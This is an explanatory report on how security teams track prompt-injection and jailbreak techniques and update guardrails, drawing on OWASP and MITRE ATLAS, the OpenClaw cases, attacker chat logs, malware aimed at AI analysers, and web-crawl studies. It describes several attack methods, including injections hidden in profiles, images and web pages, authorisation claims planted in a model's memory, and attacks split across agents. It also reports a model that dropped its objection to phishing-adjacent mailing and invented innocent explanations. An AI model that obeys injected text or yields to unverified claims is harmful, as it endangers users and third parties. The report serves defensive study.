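# Tracking new prompt-injection and jailbreak techniques and updating guardrails in response

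## The basics of prompt injection, jailbreaks, guardrails and threat intelligence

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text so far. Companies build these models into chatbots, email assistants and agents, which are programs that let a model use tools such as a web browser or a file system. Attackers manipulate these systems by writing text for the model to read, mainly through prompt injection and jailbreaks. Organisations' defences against both include guardrails, which are layers around a model that inspect inputs, outputs or actions and block, flag or limit them.

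Guardrails soon become less effective without maintenance. Cisco engineers Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* that they know of no detection system that attackers cannot bypass under some conditions. They conclude that defenders should put less effort into building the best possible detector at the outset and more into reacting quickly when somebody finds a way round it. To do this, defenders need a routine for hearing about new attacks, deciding which ones matter and changing the defences.

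### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. It is direct when the attacker is the person using the system. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025) retells an example in which a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slips in instructions meant to make it offer a large discount.

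Prompt injection is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or web page. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a real but harmless case. A software developer who was tired of recruitment spam put instructions in the "About" section of a LinkedIn profile, and automated recruiters began writing in Olde English prose and addressing the developer as "My Lord". The developer had no access to the recruiters' software but didn't need it, because the software read the profile. The same weakness matters more when a job applicant hides instructions in a CV for the screening system to approve it.

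A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. For example, if a homework helper for children refuses to swear, a pupil who gets it to swear by asking it to play a rude pirate has found a trivial jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works for many different requests, so a universal version of the pupil's trick would also get the helper to comply with many other requests it normally refuses.

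In the homework case, the problem is the pirate's output, which the provider meant to withhold. The output in the LinkedIn case was innocuous, and the problem was whose instructions the software followed. The victims also tend to differ. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a third party carries out an indirect injection and that the person harmed is often the system's own user.

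The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" have no settled usage. NIST classes a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack", a category that also includes direct prompt injection, and notes that an indirect injection can contain a jailbreak. The blogger simonw, who coined the term "prompt injection", wants to keep the two separate because developers who think injection means jailbreaking tend to ignore it. To them, a model that says something embarrassing looks like its vendor's problem. The distinction is useful for anyone keeping a list of weaknesses, though a single attack can fall under both terms.

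### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

An application usually gives the model the company's instructions, the user's request, and perhaps a web page or email that the request concerns. The software joins these into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. NIST attributes many of these applications' security problems to the lack of separate channels for the different kinds of text, and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

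*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the two attacks have a similar cause but can't be fixed the same way. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has nowhere to put such a boundary, because it only predicts the next token. The paper's author, David C, therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises organisations to reduce its likelihood and impact instead.

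Developers try to mark the boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. They also train the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag.

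They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, it rated the passages of the model's own reasoning as 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. That figure was 83% with every tag deleted and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. In the last case, the classifier rated those passages as only 2% likely to be user text. The model was relying on how the text sounded, and the tags had little effect.

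Ye and colleagues tested 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it measured the most. In another test, they reworded injected text while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the attacks succeeded largely because of their wording.

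They describe two ways a model can resist an injected command. It can identify that the command came from a web page and treat it as data, however it is phrased, or it can match the command to attacks it met in training. They argue that current defences mostly rely on matching, which breaks down when an attack looks new. If they are right, someone has to keep supplying examples of new attacks.

### What can change after a finding

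A finding is a reproducible weakness, recorded with the conditions under which it occurred. An organisation can respond to a finding by changing any of five things.

A **signature** is a fixed rule that matches text patterns of a known attack. Swanda and colleagues at Cisco write theirs in YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to combine text patterns with logical conditions. A team can release signatures quickly because they need no retraining and their effect on ordinary traffic is easy to predict. David C is wary of signatures because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. His position is closer to the Cisco team's than it seems, since they use signatures mainly against attacks that circulate as a template, and as a temporary defense while they prepare something better.

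**Classifier filters** are models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text to judge new inputs or outputs. They handle rewording much better than signatures do, but they often fail on attacks unlike anything in their training data. A retrained filter can also start blocking things that the previous version let through, so Cisco releases each new one gradually over days or weeks. NIST adds that a filter built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

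**The model's training.** A developer can train the model on attacks that have succeeded against it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a change to the agent in the company's web browser. After OpenAI found a new class of injection in internal testing, it released a retrained model and strengthened the surrounding safeguards in the same update.

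**Instructions in the context.** The system prompt is the text that an application puts before every conversation. A team can add a warning there, or put markers around outside content and tell the model to ignore any commands between them. This takes almost no effort and works immediately. But these instructions are in the same stream of text as the attack, so they make it less likely to work without ruling it out.

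**Tools and permissions.** An agent's tools limit the damage it can do. simonw singles out a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way of sending information out. An attacker who can get text to an agent with all three can steal the data. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model still follows the injected instructions. By his account, vendors promptly fixed almost all the data-stealing attacks he has collected, usually by blocking the route the data left by. David C likewise favours limits that ordinary software enforces, such as denying privileged tools to a model while it handles emails from strangers. Such limits make an assistant safer but less useful, for example when it can no longer send email.

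Whether an organisation can make these changes depends on its place in the supply chain. Google's Secure AI Framework distinguishes model creators, who train models or fine-tune them (train an existing model further on their own data), from model consumers, who build products on them. It makes both groups responsible for filtering adversarial inputs. Many companies also buy their guardrail from a specialist vendor.

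| What changes | Model's developer | Guardrail vendor | Company deploying the application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures | Only in filters it runs itself | Writes and releases them | Writes them if it runs its own guardrail |
| Classifier filters | Trains those around its own models | Trains and releases them | Decides whether to use one; can build its own |
| Model's training | Full control | None | None, unless it fine-tunes the model |
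| Instructions in context | In its own products | None | Writes the system prompt |
| Tools and permissions | In its own products | Can block an action if the guardrail inspects actions | Decides what the application may reach |

One firm can fill several roles. OpenAI trains the model inside its browser and also runs the browser, so it could change both in one release. A company that rents its model from one supplier and its guardrail from another has less control. It can rewrite the system prompt and cut permissions itself, but for other changes it has to report the problem to the supplier and wait. Users also have some control. OpenAI advises them to keep the browser agent logged out of websites where the task does not need an account.

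### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, collected and analysed so that someone can act on it. Screenshots of attacks become threat intelligence only once someone has worked out what the attacks have in common and whether the organisation's own systems are exposed.

Much of that work is identifying the technique behind a prompt. A technique is a method of attack that can be reused in many prompts. One that NIST lists is translating a request into a less common language that a model's safety training may not have covered. A team that has identified this technique can test its guardrail across many languages and requests, instead of blocking only one sentence in one language. In Swanda and colleagues' system, once an analyst has described a new technique, engineers add it to a program that applies it to a stock of harmful requests. The results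 become training data for the classifier, so the team does not have to wait until enough real attackers have used the technique.

More reports come in than anyone can study, so analysts work from intelligence requirements, which are questions written in advance to specify which threats to look for and how much each matters. A company with an email assistant might give top priority to the question "Which indirect prompt injection techniques work against assistants that can both read and send email?"

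Cisco's requirements cover particular models, applications and techniques, each with a priority score. Indirect prompt injection scores high because attackers use it often and a successful attack can do a lot of harm. The team draws its categories partly from public references such as the OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS. It reviews the scores regularly and can add a temporary requirement that lapses after 30, 60 or 90 days. Every night its software gathers new papers, blog posts and vulnerability reports and compares them with the requirements. Items above a threshold go to a human analyst, and the rest go into an archive.

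### Three rates

Claims about attacks and guardrails mostly rely on three rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that a guardrail misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a guardrail flags.

Suppose a tester sends 50 attacks to an email assistant that sits behind a guardrail. The guardrail stops 40 and misses 10, a false negative rate of 20%. The model follows the attacker's instructions in four of those 10, so the attack success rate is 4 in 50, or 8%. The tester also sends 1,000 harmless emails, and the guardrail flags five of them, a false positive rate of 0.5%. Even at this low rate, most alarms may be false where real attacks are rare.

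An attack success rate depends on both the system and the attacks used to test it. When Ye and colleagues tried to make agents upload a secret file, a standard injection succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it reached 26%. A different kind of injection with the same goal succeeded 56% to 70% of the time, so testing only the standard kind would have made most of those models look safer than they were.

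The number of attempts also matters. simonw scorns guardrail vendors who advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the guardrail, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. An adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit, will usually do better because they learn from each failure.

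### From report to record

An organisation receives reports of new techniques from public lists, records of real attacks, suppliers' advisories and its own red teaming. Red teaming means authorised attacks on one's own system, by people or software, to find weaknesses. Analysts rank each report against the intelligence requirements. An engineer tries to reproduce the attack on the organisation's own system, and if it works, the report becomes a finding. The team picks a fix, tests it on attacks and on harmless inputs, and releases it in stages so that it can withdraw the change if something breaks. At each step the team records what it decided, when, and on what evidence, so that an auditor can check that the work took place.

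## Expert lists and technique catalogues

Two public references give security teams a shared vocabulary for attacks on language models, and Cisco's analysts draw on both. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, ranks ten broad kinds of risk in its OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, publishes MITRE ATLAS, a much longer catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems.

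### How OWASP ranked the risks for 2026

OWASP published the third edition of its list in August 2026. As before, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most, but this time OWASP also compared their votes with incident records. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. About 14% of the records (1,075) had too little detail to sort, which left 6,639.

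The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders said that the list is a product of consensus, and that one noisy year of data shouldn't outweigh the judgment of the people who attack and defend these systems. They think a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first year with enough data to affect the decision.

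Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the entries and their earlier positions:

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Direct and indirect injection, now including instructions in images, audio and stored memory |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching people who should not have it |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Damage by a model with too many tools, permissions or too much autonomy |
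| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Compromised models, data or software from outside |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Tampering with what a model learns from, including in fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Requests that run up costs or exhaust computing resources |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False output that people or software act on |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Leaks of the system prompt, tool descriptions and other text meant to stay out of the user's sight |
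| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the searchable stores that supply a model with text |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Software that uses a model's output without checking it |

Unbounded Consumption rose four places and Excessive Agency rose three, the largest gains on the list. Both matter more as companies replace chatbots with agents. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, each of which costs money. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, is sceptical about the rise of Excessive Agency because an AI system needs some freedom to find and close its own security gaps. But his argument is more an objection to limiting agents' freedom than evidence that agents do little damage.

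Improper Output Handling fell furthest in the ranking, although OWASP widened the entry to include applications that automatically load links in a model's output. An attacker can use those links to send out stolen data. The entry fell because other risks overtook it, so its lower rank is not a reason to stop testing for it.

The vote and the data differed most over Misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top by number of incidents. Invicti says this is because teams still picture a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window, when the answer may now trigger an action in another system. The choice of sources probably also contributed, because models can give false answers without an attacker, and a database of AI harms will contain many such cases. A high incident count in this category is therefore a poor guide to what a team that tracks attacks should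 test.

### Why prompt injection ranks first

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although it would have missed the top ten on incident numbers alone. Averaging the ranks, with 75% weight on the vote and 25% on the incident data, would not have kept it first. It would score at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), while an entry ranked second on both would score 2 and beat it. Sensitive Information Disclosure was apparently close to second on both. Presumably, OWASP weighted a finer measure than ranks, and prompt injection was well ahead in the vote.

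OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against injection that few clean exploits reach a public database, and the count understates the danger. This is plausible but hard to disprove without more data, since a high count would also have been a reason to rank injection first. It also seems to conflict with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be true if companies follow OWASP's advice to limit what a compromised model can access, so that many successful injections do no damage worth recording.

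The count could be just as low with much weaker defences if many cases went unreported. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that many customers use. A company that finds an injection in its own assistant can rewrite the system prompt without telling anyone. In an indirect injection, the victim may never learn why the assistant misbehaved.

Alternatively, classifiers may have sorted the incidents by their consequences, so that the injections appear in the data under other names. OWASP has tagged incidents this way in its round-up of eight incidents from early 2026, which Claw Times describes. One was a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude to automate parts of their work. OWASP tagged it with Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure and tool misuse, which describe what the AI did and what leaked, but not how the attackers got the model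 to cooperate. A poisoned add-on for an AI agent is a clearer case. The "poison" can be a hidden prompt, so an analyst could reasonably file the incident under either Supply Chain or Prompt Injection. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident only one category, some injections will have ended up under other categories.

Practitioners may also overestimate the risk. Prompt injection is famous and easy to demonstrate, which could attract votes. Advait Patel, an engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, whereas the incident data shows what has caused harm.

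The classification explanation would be the easiest to test because OWASP already has the records. Reviewers could take a random sample of a few hundred incidents and record separately how each attack began and what harm it did. If many incidents labelled Excessive Agency or Sensitive Information Disclosure began with an injection, the low count is partly due to how incidents were labelled.

To test for under-reporting, researchers would need private case records from insurers or breach investigators. Suppose prompt injection made up 15% of those cases but only 2% of public ones, while other categories had similar shares in both. That would be strong evidence that victims don't disclose injections.

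Telling whether defences are working or fears are exaggerated requires counts of both attempted and successful attacks, from well-defended and poorly defended organisations. If OWASP is right, attempts should be common everywhere and should succeed much more often where defences are weak. If practitioners are overestimating the risk, even poorly defended systems should suffer few serious attacks or little harm.

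These explanations could all be partly right, and how incidents are sorted probably accounts for some of the gap. Until someone collects the missing data, prompt injection's first-place ranking is good evidence that experts are worried about it, but not a reliable measure of how often it succeeds.

### A separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that can call tools, keep memory between sessions, and affect other systems. A chatbot that only answers questions from a company's help pages mainly needs the LLM list, but an assistant that reads and sends email needs both. OWASP's entries on Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption refer readers to the agentic list for this reason.

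### How MITRE ATLAS works

ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, each of which is something the attacker wants at one stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, some with narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains mitigations for particular techniques, and case studies that describe individual attacks step by step using the catalogue's tactics and techniques.

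This structure avoids some of the problems with OWASP's incident categories. An analyst can record that an attack began with an indirect prompt injection and ended with an agent's tool sending data out, without choosing between cause and consequence.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in ATLAS as of September 2025. EC-Council, a training body, has since counted 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable number a year earlier was 112 (66 plus 46). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

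Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level, which records the kind of evidence behind it:

- **Feasible:** somebody has shown that the technique works in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users can filter the catalogue by these levels to separate emerging threats from established ones. When MITRE moves a technique from Demonstrated to Realized, a team that had postponed testing it has a reason to reconsider. But Realized, the top level, requires only one real incident, so it doesn't mean the technique is common. A technique may also remain at Demonstrated because nobody has reported the real attacks, and OWASP's incident data has the same weakness.

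### The OpenClaw report

MITRE can also publish between releases when something urgent happens. Its first rapid report, by MITRE (2026), concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer without constant supervision. The report came out on 9 February 2026 and examined four cases:

- On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read the passwords stored there for other services and, by chatting to the agent, gain full control of the isolated environment it ran in.
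- On 26 January, researchers demonstrated an attack with an add-on that contained a hidden malicious prompt. They exploited flaws in the site that distributed it to make it look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.
- On 1 February, a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could let an attacker change the agent's settings, turn off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the user's machine.
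- On 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used an indirect injection in a web page to make the agent run a tool without approval. The attack also planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts, which let the attacker keep sending it commands.

MITRE mapped each case to ATLAS techniques and drew the paths between them. Direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration came up repeatedly. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques "chokepoints". Defending a step that many attacks share can stop several at once.

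MITRE suggests using the maturity of these attacks as a rough measure of how likely they are in the real world. Four cases are too few for that, especially since researchers carried out all four, and what they chose to look for partly determines which techniques recur.

The report is better evidence for the value of the catalogue. MITRE says it discovered seven techniques unique to OpenClaw, but several others in its table had been in ATLAS since September 2025. In one of these, Modify AI Agent Configuration, an attacker changes an agent's settings, for example to disable its security features. A team that reviewed the catalogue that autumn could have tested its own agents for this weakness months before anyone demonstrated it on OpenClaw. But it would have had to devise its own fix, because even in February MITRE listed the mitigation as "still under investigation".

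### Tagging a finding and looking for gaps

The two references work well together. In an invented example, an insurer's assistant reads customers' emails and can send replies. A red-team tester emails it a photo that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant replies with another customer's claim details. The attack works in 6 of 20 attempts against version 14 of the guardrail.

The team tags the finding LLM01:2026, OWASP's code for Prompt Injection, because the attack began with an injection. It records the consequences in a separate field, as LLM02:2026 (Sensitive Information Disclosure) and LLM03:2026 (Excessive Agency). The separate fields let the team later count all its injections, because none are filed only under their consequences.

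The year in each code is essential because LLM06 changed from Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition to Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. It is also easy to consult the wrong edition. The Taiwanese blogger Eric (2026) noticed in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the new one was already elsewhere on the site.

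The team tags the way in with the ATLAS sub-technique LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect and the theft with Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. ATLAS links techniques to mitigations, so the team can also use these tags to look up possible changes. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE recommends guardrails and limits on tool use with untrusted data against both techniques. It also recommends human approval of the agent's actions against the theft.

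An appendix to the OWASP list makes it easier to move between frameworks by mapping all ten entries to nine of them: ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile (AI 600-1), the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, two other MITRE catalogues and three other OWASP documents. Previously, each entry had its own links. The appendix specifies which version of each framework it uses, so later revisions do not silently change what a mapping means. The mappings relate broad categories, so the team still has to choose the ATLAS technique that matches the attack it saw.

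The team can now look for techniques it has never tested. It goes through ATLAS, selects those that could affect the email assistant, and enters its most recent test of each. Part of the result might look like this, with maturity levels from the OpenClaw report and invented test results:

| ATLAS technique | Maturity | Last test | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | Demonstrated | September, guardrail version 12 | 0 of 50 |
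| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated | November, version 14 | 6 of 20 |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized | November, version 14 | 6 of 20 |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | Demonstrated | None | – |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Demonstrated | None | – |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | None | – |

Three techniques have no test. They are equally mature, so the team has to decide which to test first by looking at its own system. If the assistant keeps notes between emails, memory poisoning should probably come first, because one malicious email could affect how the assistant treats every later customer. If it keeps no notes, the team should mark the technique "not applicable" and give the reason, so that nobody mistakes the empty row for an oversight. The team also needs to repeat the direct injection test, because it used an older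 version of the guardrail.

MITRE is preparing material for such tests. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. They say MITRE plans to release the code publicly.

### What a covered category leaves open

A table like the insurer's is good at showing which techniques have no test, but much worse at showing how well the team has covered the others. MITRE's own staff have described this problem in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. Feffer (2026) writes in *Beyond the Heatmap* that two organisations can mark the same technique as covered but differ greatly in how well they can detect it.

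Feffer's remedy is to divide each technique into implementations, which are substantially different ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on a Windows computer through several tools, each leaving different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, its coverage is 2/8. The insurer could do the same for indirect injection, with separate entries for instructions in an email's text, a photo, an attached document and a linked web page. Its single test with a photo would then cover one of the four implementations.

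Feffer also scores each detection on robustness, meaning how hard it is for an attacker to avoid, and precision, meaning how well it separates attacks from harmless activity. A signature for the exact wording of a known injection is precise, because ordinary customers rarely write that sentence, but it isn't robust, because an attacker can reword the injection to avoid it. A coverage table that records only whether a detection exists would show the same tick for this signature as for a much better defence.

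Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) found independent evidence that shared labels can hide such differences. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, they studied detection rules from three commercial providers and one crowdsourced project, and compared the labels on rules for 37 specific threats that at least two of the products could detect. Rules that covered the same ATT&CK technique did not consistently cover the same real threats. They also found that many techniques cannot be turned into detection rules, so complete coverage is not a sensible target.

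Both works concern conventional attacks, but the problem is probably worse for language models, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, while Windows has a limited number of ways to schedule a task. CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* names more than 185 techniques that fall under a single OWASP entry, LLM01. A team with tests for 20 of them could tick off that entry while leaving almost 90% untested. No catalogue includes a technique that nobody has named yet, so even a fully ticked list is no evidence that a guardrail would resist one.

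Lists and catalogues are also too slow to be a feed of new attacks. OWASP published the previous edition of its list in November 2024, about 20 months before the next one. ATLAS is much faster, but MITRE's rapid report still appeared 15 days after the first OpenClaw case. A team that waited for it would have left its agents exposed for two weeks to an attack researchers had already made public.

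## Records of real attacks

Catalogues list possible attacks, so security teams study real ones to learn what attackers do in practice. Their sources include conversations with models, instructions planted in web pages, and incident reports. They can also study their own systems' logs.

### What attackers typed

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026), by Biasini and five colleagues at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, analyses prompt logs from attackers' computers. AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store these logs on the machines they run on. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos could collect them because the attackers had accidentally exposed them online. Talos calls the collection "a significant corpus" but gives no total. Its counts for individual cases range from two very long sessions to 64 sessions.

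Biasini's team found no sophisticated encoding in the attacks. Most of the time, an attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition.

One operator wanted to send fake account updates to millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed the recipients were former users of the operator's website. The model withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

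Some attackers made their jailbreaks longer-lasting or harder to notice. A fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, wrote a claim of authorisation into the model's persistent memory, so that it applied to every later session. The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus divided each attack among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective. Each request in such an attack would contain little to trigger a guardrail that checks requests separately, and Biasini's team found almost no sign that any guardrail intervened.

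Models sometimes refused. In the case with 64 sessions, the model wouldn't run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other sessions it helped with password attacks after the user claimed to own the site. Another attacker switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one that did the work, which no guardrail around the original model could have prevented.

These logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may write better jailbreaks. Without a total, "most of the time" is the analysts' judgment and can't be turned into a rate. Some claims of permission may have been true. One workspace contained the rules of a real bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws, and Talos thought its owner was probably a legitimate researcher.

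The attackers also had little reason to try anything harder, since simple claims worked. Their logs show the easiest methods that succeed against current safeguards. If developers train models to stop accepting unsupported claims, attackers will probably change their methods.

### Injections in malware

Security teams increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware now contains text addressed to those models. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 such samples that Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family included a comment telling AI tools that the file was harmless. The comment did not affect the program itself.

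Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different actors. A signature for that comment would have matched all nine. This is good evidence for keeping signatures in a guardrail, because many attackers don't reword what they copy.

The most effective techniques in the collection swayed the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. Fetterman points out that defenders can always find the text, because it has to be readable for the model to follow it. But they still have to recognise it, and Talos may have missed malware whose wording its search filters didn't cover.

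### Injections on the live web

Web pages are easier to study than attackers' computers because anyone can download them. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches to remove harmless ones, such as tutorials on the subject.

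Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. They were on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000 addresses. More than half of the matches were false alarms, so a guardrail that blocked pages on these phrases alone would have been wrong more often than right.

The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected servers. They sorted the combined 15,387 by apparent aim. Some had several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total:

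| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the model or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI bots reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a site, product or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these injections are defensive. Website owners use them to keep out software that copies their content, or to catch applicants who use AI to fill in forms. Only 13 were meant to steal data, which security teams tend to worry about most.

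54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. One of them, an instruction to write a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The number of injections is therefore a poor measure of how many people write them.

The search method also affects the results. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections directly told the model to replace its task, but many of the phrases they searched for were such commands. The search could easily have missed injections that made their requests politely or used wording nobody had published.

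They also tested how well the injections worked, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials, a rate reached by smaller models reading pages as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the pages kept their structure, such as the tags that mark headings and comments. Keeping that structure may be an easy improvement for teams whose software strips pages down to plain text.

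Google's threat intelligence researchers described a similar search in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). They searched monthly Common Crawl snapshots, which each hold 2–3 billion pages and leave out most social media. They first used software to look for common injection phrases, then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and then had people check the results. Most of what they found was pranks, attempts to influence AI search results, or instructions meant to help or deter AI readers.

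Google found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly by people who seemed to be experimenting. It saw no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of injections on live pages in the same week.

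Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied injections in data collected by the company's products. Its report, *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), describes 12 cases, including a scam advert with hidden text meant to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker.

In Unit 42's data, 14.2% of the injections were meant to destroy data. The closest category in Khodayari and colleagues' study, commands to delete files or databases, contains 157 injections, or about 1%. Much of the gap is probably due to the different samples, since a security company's telemetry is likely to contain more malicious sites than a general archive. Unit 42 publishes percentages without totals, so readers can't tell how many injections the 14.2% represents.

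It also rates an injection's severity by the harm its author intended, because defenders seldom learn which injections succeed. One injection, in the visible footer of a personal website, was rated critical because it sought sensitive information. A critical rating therefore doesn't mean that an attack was likely to succeed.

### Incident reports

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) publishes a round-up of notable incidents about once a quarter. The first of 2026 covered 1 January to 11 April and included the breach of Mexican government agencies, which exposed roughly 150 GB of data, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. The second-quarter edition has six cases, and the third-quarter edition maps its entries to OWASP's 2026 lists.

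OWASP selects these cases from incidents and flaws that are already public. The OWASP GenAI Security Project says that the first-quarter report isn't exhaustive, and the second-quarter report mixes attacks with technical disclosures, in which researchers describe a weakness that attackers may never have exploited. The fall from eight cases to six is therefore not evidence that attacks became rarer. A round-up is more useful as a source of examples, since a team can check whether each one could have happened to its own systems.

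*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tries to count cases more systematically. By 17 November it listed 289 reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did. Of these, 146 are "confirmed" by someone with direct evidence, such as the model's provider or the victim, and the evidence for the rest is graded "strong" or "suspected". But 201 of the cases come from a single independent publisher. According to the site, its numbers show what people noticed and wrote up, so the rise from 80 cases in 2025 to 177 in 2026 could partly reflect more interest in the subject.

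Not every attack that uses AI involves a jailbreak, and when one does, the public report often leaves out the prompts. Leaving them out protects other companies from copycats, but a defender may then learn what the attacker stole without learning which technique to test.

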